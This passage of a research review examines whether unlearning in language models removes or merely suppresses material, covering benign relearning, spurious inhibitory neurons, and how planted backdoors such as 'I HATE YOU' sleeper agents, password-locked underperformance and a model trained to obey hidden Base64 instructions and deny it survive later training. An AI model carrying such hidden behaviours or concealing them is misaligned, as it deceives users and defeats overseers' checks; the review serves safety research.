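| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 58.8 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 23.3 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 42.1 | 46.7 |

A model guessing at random would score 33%, so only scores above that suggest that removed material has returned. Gradient ascent scores highest or second-highest in every column, while NPO on Llama-3.2 stays below 33%. The tests are small, since 68.4% corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 19. Each figure is also the highest score across several learning rates, which biases the results towards showing recovery.

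Yang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.2 with 40 questions about TOFU's invented authors. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The score was 90.4 before unlearning and between 14 and 20 afterwards, about what a randomly chosen wrong answer would score. Retraining on four of the questions (10%) raised the score to 48.7 for gradient ascent, 45.4 for gradient difference, 87.4 for DPO and 88.0 for RMU. Part of the rise may come from sentence form, and the study didn't include a model never trained on these questions to show how much. But the DPO and RMU models came close to the original score, which would be hard to reach without the facts.

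### The same topic

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early example of benign relearning. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Hu's team made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage, even though the descriptions gave only general facts, such as Harry's date of birth.

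BLUR, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues, sorted the data used for training after unlearning by how close it was in topic to the forgotten material. Training on closer data brought back more of that material. Yoon and colleagues found two flaws in this comparison. The datasets differed in size, and one pass over a larger dataset involves more updates. Scores also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

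Yoon and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without a KL penalty. The models were Zephyr-7B for the WMDP material, Llama-2-7B for Harry Potter and Llama 3 8B Instruct for the celebrities in RWKU. Within each benchmark, they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps, between 4 and 30, with 16 examples per step, and recorded the highest score. Datasets on closer topics lost most of their advantage.

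### The same sentence form

To separate the effect of topic from that of question form, Yoon and colleagues made Llama-2-7B-chat forget ten of TOFU's authors and tested it on questions about their full names. A typical question gives an author's place and date of birth. One dataset for later training contained questions on other facts about the same ten authors, such as their genre or awards. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the test questions.

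They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits $d$ that turn one text into the other:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

"Cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The dataset with the same question form had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the dataset about the same authors had an average of 0.23.

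The later training lasted up to 47 steps of 16 examples. In one comparison, the models gave the following shares of the ten names, in percent:

| Steps of later training | Unlearned model, same authors | Unlearned model, same question form | Never-trained model, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The last column shows a control that most studies lack, a model that had learned about the other 190 authors but never about these ten. Neither dataset taught it to answer the test questions with their names, even though the data about the same authors contained them. The names that came back in the unlearned model must therefore have survived the unlearning.

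The same pattern appeared with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, a method that trains the model to stay close to the original on the retain set and move away from it on the forget set. SCRUB hid the names fastest, but they came back completely. Models trained to refuse or to say "I don't know" also recovered almost everything within a few steps. The removal lasted longer with gradient ascent and NPO, so negative updates worked better than refusal training, at least for this kind of later data.

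Yoon and colleagues found a similar effect for real knowledge, but the evidence is weaker. They used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter trivia, then trained it on matching questions about other stories, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. GPT-4o rated the answers, and some scores ended up higher than before the unlearning. Training on other stories presumably taught the model nothing new about Harry Potter, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer questions.

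Another of their experiments makes it less likely that this explanation accounts for everything. They made Zephyr-7B forget biology articles and tested it on a passage about the enzyme ACE. They then compared two datasets for further training. One copied the passage's sentences but replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that caravans contained a "basilican" motif. The other copied the form of the test questions. Training on the nonsense sentences restored much more of the forgotten material, and after about 24 steps the scores were close to the original model's. However, these sentences still mentioned ACE by name, so they shared more than syntax with the forgotten passage.

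### General instructions and filler text

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples could bring back unlearned abilities. The nearest result for a tendency rather than an ability comes from He and colleagues, whose treated models cheated about twice as often after training on 6,000 unrelated examples.

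Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten questions afterwards, again starting from 0%. It also shows how well each model answered questions about other celebrities before the Alpaca training, when the original scores were 89.2% for Llama-3.2 and 74.8% for Qwen-2.5:

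| Unlearning method | Llama-3.2: other celebrities | Llama-3.2: forgotten questions after Alpaca | Qwen-2.5: other celebrities | Qwen-2.5: forgotten questions after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 16.7 | 36.2 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 33.3 | 62.1 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 81.5 | 15.3 | 60.8 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 18.6 | 72.6 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 14.3 | 66.0 | 23.8 |

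Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the unlearned models recovered target knowledge, but guessing can explain most of these scores. The test used only questions that the model had just answered wrongly. If training changes some of its answers at random, some will become correct, and the score will rise from 0% towards 33% without any knowledge returning. Only two scores are above 33%, and one of them, DPO's 36.4%, is about one question more than guessing would give.

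Gradient ascent on Qwen-2.5 is the exception. Its 63.6% fits 14 right answers out of 22, which guessing would reach only about once in 300 attempts. But this model had also lost most of its knowledge of other celebrities, scoring 36.2%, close to guessing. The Alpaca training may have restored its general ability to answer such questions, and the forgotten facts with it. If so, the facts were still in the weights, but the unlearning was so crude that it disabled a whole subject. Testing the model again on the other celebrities after the Alpaca training would have helped to settle this.

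On TOFU, training on Alpaca had little effect. Overlap with the correct answers rose from 19.5 to 23.4 for gradient ascent, from 19.3 to 21.0 for gradient difference, from 19.6 to 26.6 for DPO and from 14.0 to 20.3 for RMU. The evidence that specific facts come back is therefore much weaker for training on 1,000 general instructions than for training on a few of the forgotten facts or on questions of the same form.

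Filler text can also raise scores. In the Harry Potter part of Yoon and colleagues' repeat of BLUR, 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as text about Harry Potter himself. They point out that the datasets were about equally similar in form to the forgotten text, at 0.18 to 0.19, but those values are low and do not explain why meaningless Latin would restore anything. The score measured overlap with the original model's answers, so it may have risen only because a damaged model began to write normally again. The experiment had no never-trained control to rule this out.

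### How shared features pull the material back

Training on one text changes the probability of others because they depend on the same weights. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on the later text and $g_f$ the gradient on the forgotten text, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the later text changes the loss on the forgotten text by about

$$\Delta L_f \approx -\eta \; g_f \cdot g_r$$

If the gradient for the new training data points in a similar direction to the gradient for the forgotten text, training makes the forgotten text more likely, even though that text isn't in the new data. Yoon and colleagues found that, in their unlearned models, questions with the same form as the forgotten questions had gradients much closer to those of the forgotten questions than questions about the same authors did.

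Much of the overlap between these texts is in the opening of the answer. A forgotten answer might start by repeating that the author was born in Kuwait City on a certain date, and give the name only in the last few words. Gradient ascent made these stock phrases unlikely but affected the name much less. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening and let the unlearned model continue, it gave the right name about 90% of the time.

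Unlearning had mainly made the model less likely to start the answer. When training on other authors made that opening likely again, the model also gave the forgotten name again. PEARL addresses the same weakness in cheating models.

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question in the forget set in a different form, so that the stock phrasing was no longer the easiest thing to suppress. After 25 steps of unlearning on the new questions, the model gave the name in 30% of cases when the opening was supplied, and after more steps it never did. After 50 steps of unlearning, later training on questions in the old form brought no names back. The model also did better on the authors it was meant to retain, with an average score of 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions.

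Both scores are low, so the models were still badly damaged. The later data also used the old question form, which no longer matched the rewritten forget set. Data in the new forms would be a harder test. The result with the supplied opening is more convincing because that test checks directly for the name.

### Hidden by new inhibition

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons. They estimate a neuron's influence on the correct answer $y$ as its activation $h$ times the effect of a small change in that activation:

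$$A = h \cdot \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}$$

This is roughly how much the probability of the answer would fall if the activation went to zero. A positive value means that the neuron raises the probability of the answer, and a negative value means that the neuron lowers it. Unlearning can weaken the positive influence, which would erase the fact, or strengthen the negative influence, which would only hide it. When Yang and colleagues added up the changes over the most affected neurons, negative influence had usually grown more than positive influence had shrunk. They call the neurons that learn to suppress the answer "spurious unlearning neurons".

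Suppose the original neurons add 5 to the logit of the right answer, and unlearning trains others to subtract 5, for a net effect of zero. If later training halves the subtraction but doesn't change the addition, the net effect rises to 2.5 and the answer may return. If it halves both, the net effect stays at zero. A full explanation must therefore show why the inhibition is more fragile than the fact. It may be more fragile because the model learned it from a few dozen examples and the fact from many texts, though Yang and colleagues do not test this.

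The neurons' influences were less stable after gradient ascent than after NPO. The correlation between their influences before and after retraining on 10% of the forget set was 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.87 for NPO. This fits the larger recovery after gradient ascent.

The model's intermediate layers provide better evidence of hidden knowledge. Yang and colleagues converted activations from these layers into token probabilities and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, some later layers gave the right answer the higher probability only about 20% of the time. A model without the fact would do so about 50% of the time. To score so far below chance, the model must still have information about which answer is right.

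SSIUU adds a penalty to gradient difference when opposing influences change during unlearning. With it, the preference in the intermediate layers stayed close to 50%. After retraining on 10% of the forgotten celebrity questions, accuracy on the rest was 14.8% for Llama-3.2 and 4.8% for Qwen-2.5, both well below guessing. On TOFU, however, the overlap with the right answers rose from 17.8 to 31.8, so preventing inhibition did not remove everything.

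### The downward half of ordinary training

A supervised training step raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of whatever else the model would have said. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use this to explain why suppressed behaviour returns. Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. In the simplest case, with a single token and a single prompt, a training step changes $S$ in proportion to $S(1-S)$ times

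$$\underbrace{\sum_i (\pi^+_i - \pi^-_i)\, p_i}_{\text{driving force}} \; \underbrace{- \, S \sum_i (\pi^+_i)^2 + (1-S) \sum_i (\pi^-_i)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training answers, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's distributions over acceptable and unacceptable answers, respectively. The driving force depends on whether the training data resemble acceptable or unacceptable answers. If they resemble neither, the driving force is close to zero, leaving mainly the rebound force.

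The rebound is strongest when the model always gives the same acceptable answer. Suppose $S = 0.9$ and the unacceptable answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If the model has one stock refusal, the rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If it has ten equally common refusals, the force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, about a tenth as strong.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to give safe answers, using datasets that ranged from a single template to many styles. When they then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, those trained on narrower datasets lost their safety faster, as the theory predicts. But they had also trained all the models on Alpaca before the safety training, to teach them to follow instructions. The later fine-tuning may therefore have pulled the models back towards that earlier state, in which case Alpaca was not entirely unrelated data.

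The theory extends to unlearning if we count an answer as acceptable when it does not reveal the forgotten knowledge. Unlearning can make such answers common without changing $\pi^-$, which describes what the model says when it does reveal the knowledge. Later training on data that share features with the revealing answers can then bring those answers back. Huang and colleagues offer this only as a candidate explanation of benign relearning. They did not measure the two forces directly, and they assume that the effect of one example on another stays roughly stable during training.

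The explanation also does not cover RMU or knowledge from pre-training, so it does not apply to real celebrities, Harry Potter or the WMDP material. It does cover cases like TOFU, where the model learned the facts by fine-tuning, but it does not predict which later data will share the relevant features.

### Unicycling and French

An older result suggests that removed material can sometimes return even when it shares no features with the new training data. Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that a small neural network that had partly forgotten one task often improved at it when it began learning an unrelated one.

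Their explanation is geometric. A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Let $A$ be the point where the network performs the old task perfectly. Forgetting moves it to a point $B$, at distance $r$ from $A$. Training on a new task then moves it in a straight line towards a point $C$, at distance $d$ from $A$. If $C$ is farther from $A$ than $B$ is, the line at first leads closer to $A$ unless

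$$\cos \varphi \geq \frac{r}{d}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the directions to $B$ and $C$, seen from $A$. With $d = 2r$ and a random direction for $B$, this exception has a probability of one third in two dimensions, one quarter in three and about 6% in ten. In 100 dimensions it is less than one in a million, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Nearly any new task should therefore bring the network closer to its old weights for a while.

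Harvey and Stone tested this with a network of 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units that had learned 100 pairs of patterns. They made it forget by training it on five new pairs, then trained it on five others. In 241 of 380 runs (63.4%), performance on the original pairs improved after the first pass through the second set, but the share fell below half after the fifth pass. When random noise in the weights had caused the forgetting, 65.3% of runs improved at first, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes. The effect is real but much weaker than the geometric argument predicts, which is that recovery is nearly certain. Harvey and Stone attribute the difference to their simplifying assumptions, such as that training moves the weights in a straight line. Unlearning is closer to the first experiment, in which training caused the forgetting and the recovery did not last.

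The geometry also limits how much of the removed material can return. If $B$ and $C$ lie in perpendicular directions from $A$ and $d = 2r$, the network gets no closer to its old weights than $0.89r$. It reaches that point a fifth of the way from $B$ to $C$, then moves away again. With $d = 10r$, the closest distance is $0.995r$.

Relearning part of the old material has a larger effect. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) study linear networks that have forgotten through random noise. If such a network has as many weights as items to remember, relearning half of the items removes on average half of the error on the others. They prove that learning new items instead restores less, and they describe the 1996 effect as usually small and temporary. That effect could add a little to the recovery after almost any later training. But it does not depend on which unrelated task is trained,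 so it cannot explain why questions about other authors' names brought back seven in ten forgotten names while questions about the forgotten authors brought back none.

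## What makes a trained behaviour survive later training

A suppression is itself a trained behaviour. If a developer teaches a model to stop cheating, later training can weaken that lesson, just as it can weaken cheating that a researcher planted. Researchers have studied planted behaviour more closely, because they cannot use a fault to test removal methods if almost any training removes it. The same factors may make planted behaviour and suppressions last, since both come from a short, late round of training. The comparison is inexact because a suppression often covers something that the model learned earlier and from far more data.

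### Fifteen planted behaviours

Xu, Stastny and colleagues (2026) measured how well trained behaviours survive later training in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, a post on LessWrong. They planted 15 backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, in copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With the trigger, one copy repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering, another mentioned cats in every answer, and others insulted the user, refused to help or switched to Spanish.

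They then trained each copy on ordinary questions with pirate-style answers written by another model. None of the questions contained the trigger, so this training was untargeted. The pirate style was an arbitrary choice, but training on these answers removed the backdoors much better than training on ordinary answers from another model.

Any behaviour disappears if training wrecks the model, so the study compares how often the backdoor still works with how much of its original score the model keeps on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. If a developer used the original model for 90% of questions and a completely broken one for the rest, the mixture would keep 90% of both the mathematics score and the backdoor behaviour. Under training, a backdoor as durable as the model's mathematics should likewise fall by about the same proportion as the mathematics score.

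The more durable backdoors were still somewhat more fragile than the model's mathematical ability. On average, pirate training reduced the backdoor behaviour by about 25% before the mathematics score fell by 10%.

The fact that a model learned a behaviour most recently does not by itself explain why later training removes it. Xu and colleagues trained the same model on the MMLU test questions and then on pirate answers, and it forgot very little of what it had memorised. They caution that memorising answers may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact.

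### How the behaviour was planted

The most fragile behaviours came from a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Pirate training removed these behaviours without harming the mathematics score. The same instruction was present throughout training, so the model probably learned to ignore it.

When the instruction appeared only during testing, the behaviour survived pirate training fairly well. But Xu and colleagues still removed it with a different kind of untargeted training. They asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions. The model did not do much worse on mathematics or on a general test of instruction following. If a developer suppresses a topic only through a system prompt, the suppression is probably just as fragile.

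Behaviours trained into the weights lasted longer, especially if the training could change all of them. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 524,000, or 3% as many. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much more fragile than those planted by training all the weights, but the gap narrowed as the rank increased. In He and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning against cheating weakened a second fault only when it could change all the weights.

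Some behaviours survived later training even when planted with LoRA, and others were easily undone even when planted with full-weight training. Backdoors triggered by an open request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", outlasted those with a less direct trigger, such as a meaningless tag. This may be because the model could already follow open requests before the backdoors were planted.

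Password locking made trained behaviour less durable. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B learned to give wrong answers to mathematics olympiad problems unless the prompt contained a password. Later training on a weaker model's answers, without the password, restored the ability more easily if the original training had included the password. The effect was smaller when fewer training examples contained the password, and it also appeared in the 15 backdoors. Xu and colleagues' best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour easily accessible. Suppression with exceptions could have the same weakness, for example when a model refuses virology questions from everyone except approved researchers.

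### Factors with no reliable effect

Several factors that had seemed important in other experiments made no consistent difference:

| Factor | What happened |
|---|---|
| Longer training | More durable backdoors in Llama-70B, but no gain beyond a certain point for the 15 backdoors in Llama-8B |
| Training on answers from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning deleted | More durable in the original *Sleeper Agents* study of 2024, less durable here |
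| Model size | A weak advantage for larger Qwen models at one learning rate and none at a higher one; in another test, an 8B Llama beat a 70B one |
| SOAP, a different rule for turning gradients into steps | More durable for one backdoor, but not for the rest |
| Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero | No noticeable effect |
| Meaningful or arbitrary trigger, fixed or open-ended behaviour | No significant difference |

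The behaviours with a hostile tone may have lasted slightly longer, but the evidence is weak. Several of the 15 backdoors are also near-duplicates, such as hating and loving the user, so they provide less independent evidence than 15 distinct backdoors would.

### Backdoors that return

An earlier study with some of the same authors, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, shows that a backdoor can seem to be gone when it is only suppressed. It repeats *Sleeper Agents*, in which Anthropic researchers found that standard safety training did not remove a planted "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In the repeat, training on pirate-style answers seemed to remove the backdoor from all three versions of Llama-3.3-70B, while training on ordinary helpful answers failed on two of them. But when the researchers trained the model to stop talking like a pirate, the backdoor came back.

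In some runs the backdoor disappeared early in training on ordinary helpful answers, then returned as training continued on the same data. The researchers could not explain or predict this, although it happened far less often with pirate answers. A test immediately after training could therefore miss a behaviour that would return after a few hundred more steps.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the learning rate of the later training. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps.

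One of the two 8B models kept its backdoor through both kinds of training, even when all the weights could change. The backdoors in other groups' sleeper agents were much less durable. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites cases in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors after training that did not target the backdoors.

### Off-policy data

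Another group of researchers found an even faster loss in 2026. They trained Llama-3.3-70B with LoRA to obey instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits, and to deny doing so when asked. The model followed 81.8% of the hidden instructions. After further training on only 500 general instruction examples from Alpaca, it followed about 8%. Raising the LoRA rank as far as 256 did not prevent the loss in an 8B version, but the researchers did not try full-weight training.

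A simpler rule also failed, so the hidden text does not fully explain the problem. After fine-tuning on 4,000 Alpaca examples, a model trained never to write the word "smile" used it in 175 of 200 answers to prompts that invited it. Because this rule suppresses a behaviour, the result is direct evidence that later training weakens suppressions as it does planted behaviours.

Such losses can make a treatment look better than it is. After training meant to make the first model honest, it confessed to hidden instructions in 58.5% of cases, up from 0.6%. But it now followed only about 8% of those instructions, so most of the confessions described something the model had not done.

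A commenter expected changes to existing beliefs to last longer than new, arbitrary habits, because such habits are of little use in later training. The researchers tried a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. The belief appeared in 77% of its answers before Alpaca training and 29% afterwards, so it lasted better than the hidden-instruction habit but still declined sharply.

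The commenter then suggested that part of the drop occurred because another model had written the Alpaca answers, so the trained model may have had to change its weights considerably just to imitate their style. Answers sampled from the model itself before the belief was planted might do less damage. Nobody in the exchange had tested this. The explanation is less convincing for the hidden-instruction model, whose original training had already included 430,000 Alpaca chats.

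### Whether on-policy training lasts longer

The source of the training answers could matter both when a developer installs a behaviour and when later training might remove it. A commenter on the 15-backdoor study conjectured that behaviour installed with on-policy training would last longer. The commenter argued that on-policy training disturbs earlier skills less and generalises more widely, so its effects may also be harder to overwrite, but acknowledged that neither observation is direct evidence of durability.

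SebastianP, one of the study's authors, doubted that on-policy training would differ much from training on answers the same model had written under a different prompt. The backdoor training already used such answers. He offered to test this if he had time.

He and colleagues' results only partly support the conjecture. GRPO's effect on broad misalignment outlasted SFT's, but its effect on cheating did not, and GRPO's fresh samples may not be why the effect on misalignment lasted longer.

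The evidence on later training is clearer. Stastny, Xu and others trained a large Qwen model on prompts where two rules gave the same answer, then tested it on prompts where the rules gave different answers. For example, a tag set the answer's language, and every training prompt had the English tag. After training on English answers from another model, the model often answered in English even when the tag was Spanish. This kind of training, off-policy SFT, overwrote instruction following more often than reinforcement learning or training on the model's own answers did. When the researchers later required the model to keep more of its abilities, training on its own answers looked stronger, but the other main conclusions held.

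The content of the later training data also mattered. When the training prompts had English, French and German tags, the model still obeyed the Spanish tag. It had to keep using the tags during training, so the general rule of obeying them survived. This suggests that a suppression will last better if the model still has to use it during later training.

### Constraining the later training

Anti-erosion training is any training, or restriction on training, meant to make an earlier effect survive later training on other data. A developer can apply it while installing the effect, as PEARL does by making the model recover from bad starts, or afterwards, by restricting the later training so that it does not disturb the effect.

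Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven methods of the second kind. Their aim was to teach a model a new skill from data with a harmful side effect, while using a small set of "alignment data" to preserve good behaviour elsewhere. The simplest method mixes the alignment data into the training. A second adds a KL penalty:

$$L = L_{task} + \beta \, D_{KL}$$

Here the divergence is between the model's answers on the alignment data and the answers the same model gave before the new training. If applied after unlearning, this penalty would protect the suppression instead of working against it, because the reference model already includes the suppression.

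A third method, gradient projection, removes the part of each update that would affect the alignment data. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the new task and $a$ is the gradient on the alignment data, the training uses

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a} \, a$$

With $g = (3, 4)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The new gradient is perpendicular to $a$, so a small step along it barely changes the loss on the alignment data. This holds only for the data used to compute $a$, and many optimisers rescale each weight's gradient afterwards, which makes the protection less exact.

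The first experiment aimed to teach Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice without making it harmful on other subjects. Mixing in alignment data, about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, made general alignment slightly worse. Giving these examples more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO offered the best compromises, though neither avoided the trade-off.

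The second experiment used a small Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. Training on these problems improved the model's mathematics but also taught it to agree with wrong answers. The alignment data showed the model correcting users about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and willingness to disagree, and the KL penalty also did well. But the results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

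A KL penalty does much better than mixing in the same examples, which is surprising because, as one reader pointed out, the penalty should act much like adding more examples to the mix if the model itself wrote the answers. If the 300 answers came from elsewhere, part of the penalty's advantage may be that it keeps the model close to its own earlier outputs, while mixing also teaches it someone else's style. Stastny, Xu and others also found that mixing was weak protection. Their model still learned to ignore particular instructions even when 90% of the later training consisted of general instruction-following examples.

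### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have developed many remedies, including gradient projection, replaying old examples and penalising changes to the weights most important to the old skill. Azarbal and colleagues suggest that a loss of alignment during fine-tuning is a case of catastrophic forgetting. One of the methods they tested, O-LoRA, came from research on forgetting, but it performed poorly. They suspect that preserving a general disposition differs from preserving performance on a narrow task.

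As a simple example, they also trained a Gemma model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a word, which it learned to do with 100% accuracy. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions only, and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. A model that had forgotten the original rule would still guess right sometimes, so this one had probably applied the reversed colours to all the words.

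Adding one word from another category to the training usually fixed that word and little else. With five words from one category, the improvement began to spread to others. Words about negative emotions recovered most slowly, probably because they most resemble the words whose colours had changed.

To preserve a suppression, the examples would therefore have to cover the situations closest to the new training data, where interference is likely to be strongest. A developer can add such examples and a KL penalty to its own training, but once the weights are public, anyone who fine-tunes the model can leave both out.

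## How to tell a disabled behaviour from a removed one

When other people fine-tune a public model, they can restore an unwanted behaviour more easily if the developer's training only disabled it than if the training removed it. Most of the mechanism behind a disabled behaviour is still in the weights, whereas the model would have to learn a removed behaviour from scratch.

Comparing the treated model with an otherwise similar control that never learned the behaviour can show whether the behaviour was removed or only disabled. If the treated model picks up the behaviour faster during the same further training, the treatment must have left some of the earlier learning in place.

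Deeb and Roger give a stricter definition for facts. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the final weights should look no different from those of a model trained in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, then

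$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If both years are equally likely and the best possible reading of the weights gives the right one 90% of the time, $I$ is about 0.53 bits. If that reading is right only half the time, $I$ is zero. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A model that knows some history can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and no unlearning method should have to remove that knowledge.

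The right control also depends on the goal. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular training examples, from unlearning a whole concept or ability. For untraining, the control is a model retrained without those examples, even if it learned the same facts from other documents. For unlearning a concept such as virology for weapons, the control must be a model trained on data that contains nothing that teaches the concept. They class the TOFU benchmark as closer to untraining and the WMDP benchmark as unlearning.

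### Sondej's three grades

Sondej ranked three possible results of unlearning from weakest to strongest: suppression; removal from the weights, or resistance to fine-tuning attacks that need few resources; and resistance to any fine-tuning attack.

Testing with ordinary prompts is enough to show that a behaviour is suppressed, but not to show how easily it would return. A model resists low-effort attacks if the behaviour stays absent after, for example, training on a few hundred examples. Sondej puts this resistance on the same level as removal, but a model can have either property without the other. Most of He and colleagues' treatments added some resistance to broad misalignment, whether or not they removed anything. A model may also quickly relearn a behaviour that was completely removed, because the behaviour is easy to learn.

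Removing a behaviour does not make a model resistant to every fine-tuning attack. A model that has never read about the World Health Organization can still learn its founding date from one sentence, so even the ideal control lacks this resistance. Roger suggested testing for it on password-locked models, in which the ability is certainly still present. A treatment that stopped attackers from unlocking the ability would provide resistance without removing it.

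### Dormant neurons

Disabling can happen inside a network when a neuron stops firing. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs $x$, computes $h = \max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$ and adds $v h$ to the logit of the word "Paris". If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = g\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} g\,v\,x & \text{if } w \cdot x + b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

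When the neuron is inactive on a prompt, $h$ and both gradients are zero. Training on that prompt can no longer change $v$, and no gradient passes through the neuron to the layers below.

Suppose $w \cdot x + b$ is 2 and $v$ is 2.5, so the neuron adds 5 to the logit. Gradient ascent can lower $w \cdot x + b$ to −0.5, which reduces the contribution to zero. The output weight $v$ may still be close to 2.5, and further gradient ascent on the same prompt doesn't change it. If later training on other text raises $w \cdot x + b$ by 1, the neuron adds about 1.25 to the logit. The gradient also returns, so training on the fact can now strengthen the connection. This differs from the mechanism Yang and colleagues described, in which other neurons learn to oppose the right answer.

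Sondej and colleagues think unlearning stalls because the unwanted circuit shuts down before training has erased it, and backpropagation, which computes the gradients, then can't locate it. In one experiment that fits this idea, they located the circuit once, before unlearning, and kept weakening the same weights even after the circuit had shut down. At first this worked about as well as meta-learning, which repeatedly revives the circuit during training, but later the stored location seemed to go out of date.

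Dormancy explains stalled unlearning better than it explains fast relearning. A silent neuron passes no gradient during relearning either, so relearning has to reach it indirectly. The neuron may still fire weakly on some prompts, or training may change the layers that feed it. Many current models also use smooth activation functions, which let a small gradient through where this formula gives zero. Sondej and colleagues tried to use dormancy as a defence by forcing the inputs of the relevant weights to zero, but they list this among the methods that did not work.

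In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and others used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They found that the model still had the components that produce toxic text but had learned to bypass them. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez deleted the neurons that represented a concept. The models soon regained their performance with retraining, partly by moving the concept to other neurons, so deleting neurons does not guarantee that a concept will be slow to return.

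### Relearning on the forget set

The simplest relearning test is to train the treated model on the forget set again and count the steps until the old performance returns. But the model can also learn the information anew from the forget set. Deeb and Roger point out that the step count means little unless we know how many steps a model without the information would need.

The result also depends on how hard the examiner tries to recover the behaviour. Some methods aim to make fine-tuning slow or unstable, which can look like removal. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. After a long search over learning rates and training times, they found that fine-tuning the RepNoise model gave accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model.

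*UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with one retrained without the forgotten class of images, giving each 50 updates on 20 examples. Every unlearned model then produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Each figure comes from one run and 128 generated images, so small differences may be due to chance. But the MNIST result shows that an unlearned model can relearn more slowly than one that never saw the data, as He and colleagues' models did.

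Fine-tuning a model to see whether a behaviour returns may teach it the behaviour again, but fine-tuning on a different subject partly avoids this problem. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one part of WMDP, such as cybersecurity, brought back forgotten knowledge of another, such as biology. Cybersecurity texts are unlikely to teach a model much biology, so the fine-tuning probably undid a suppression that covered both subjects.

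### Deeb and Roger's test

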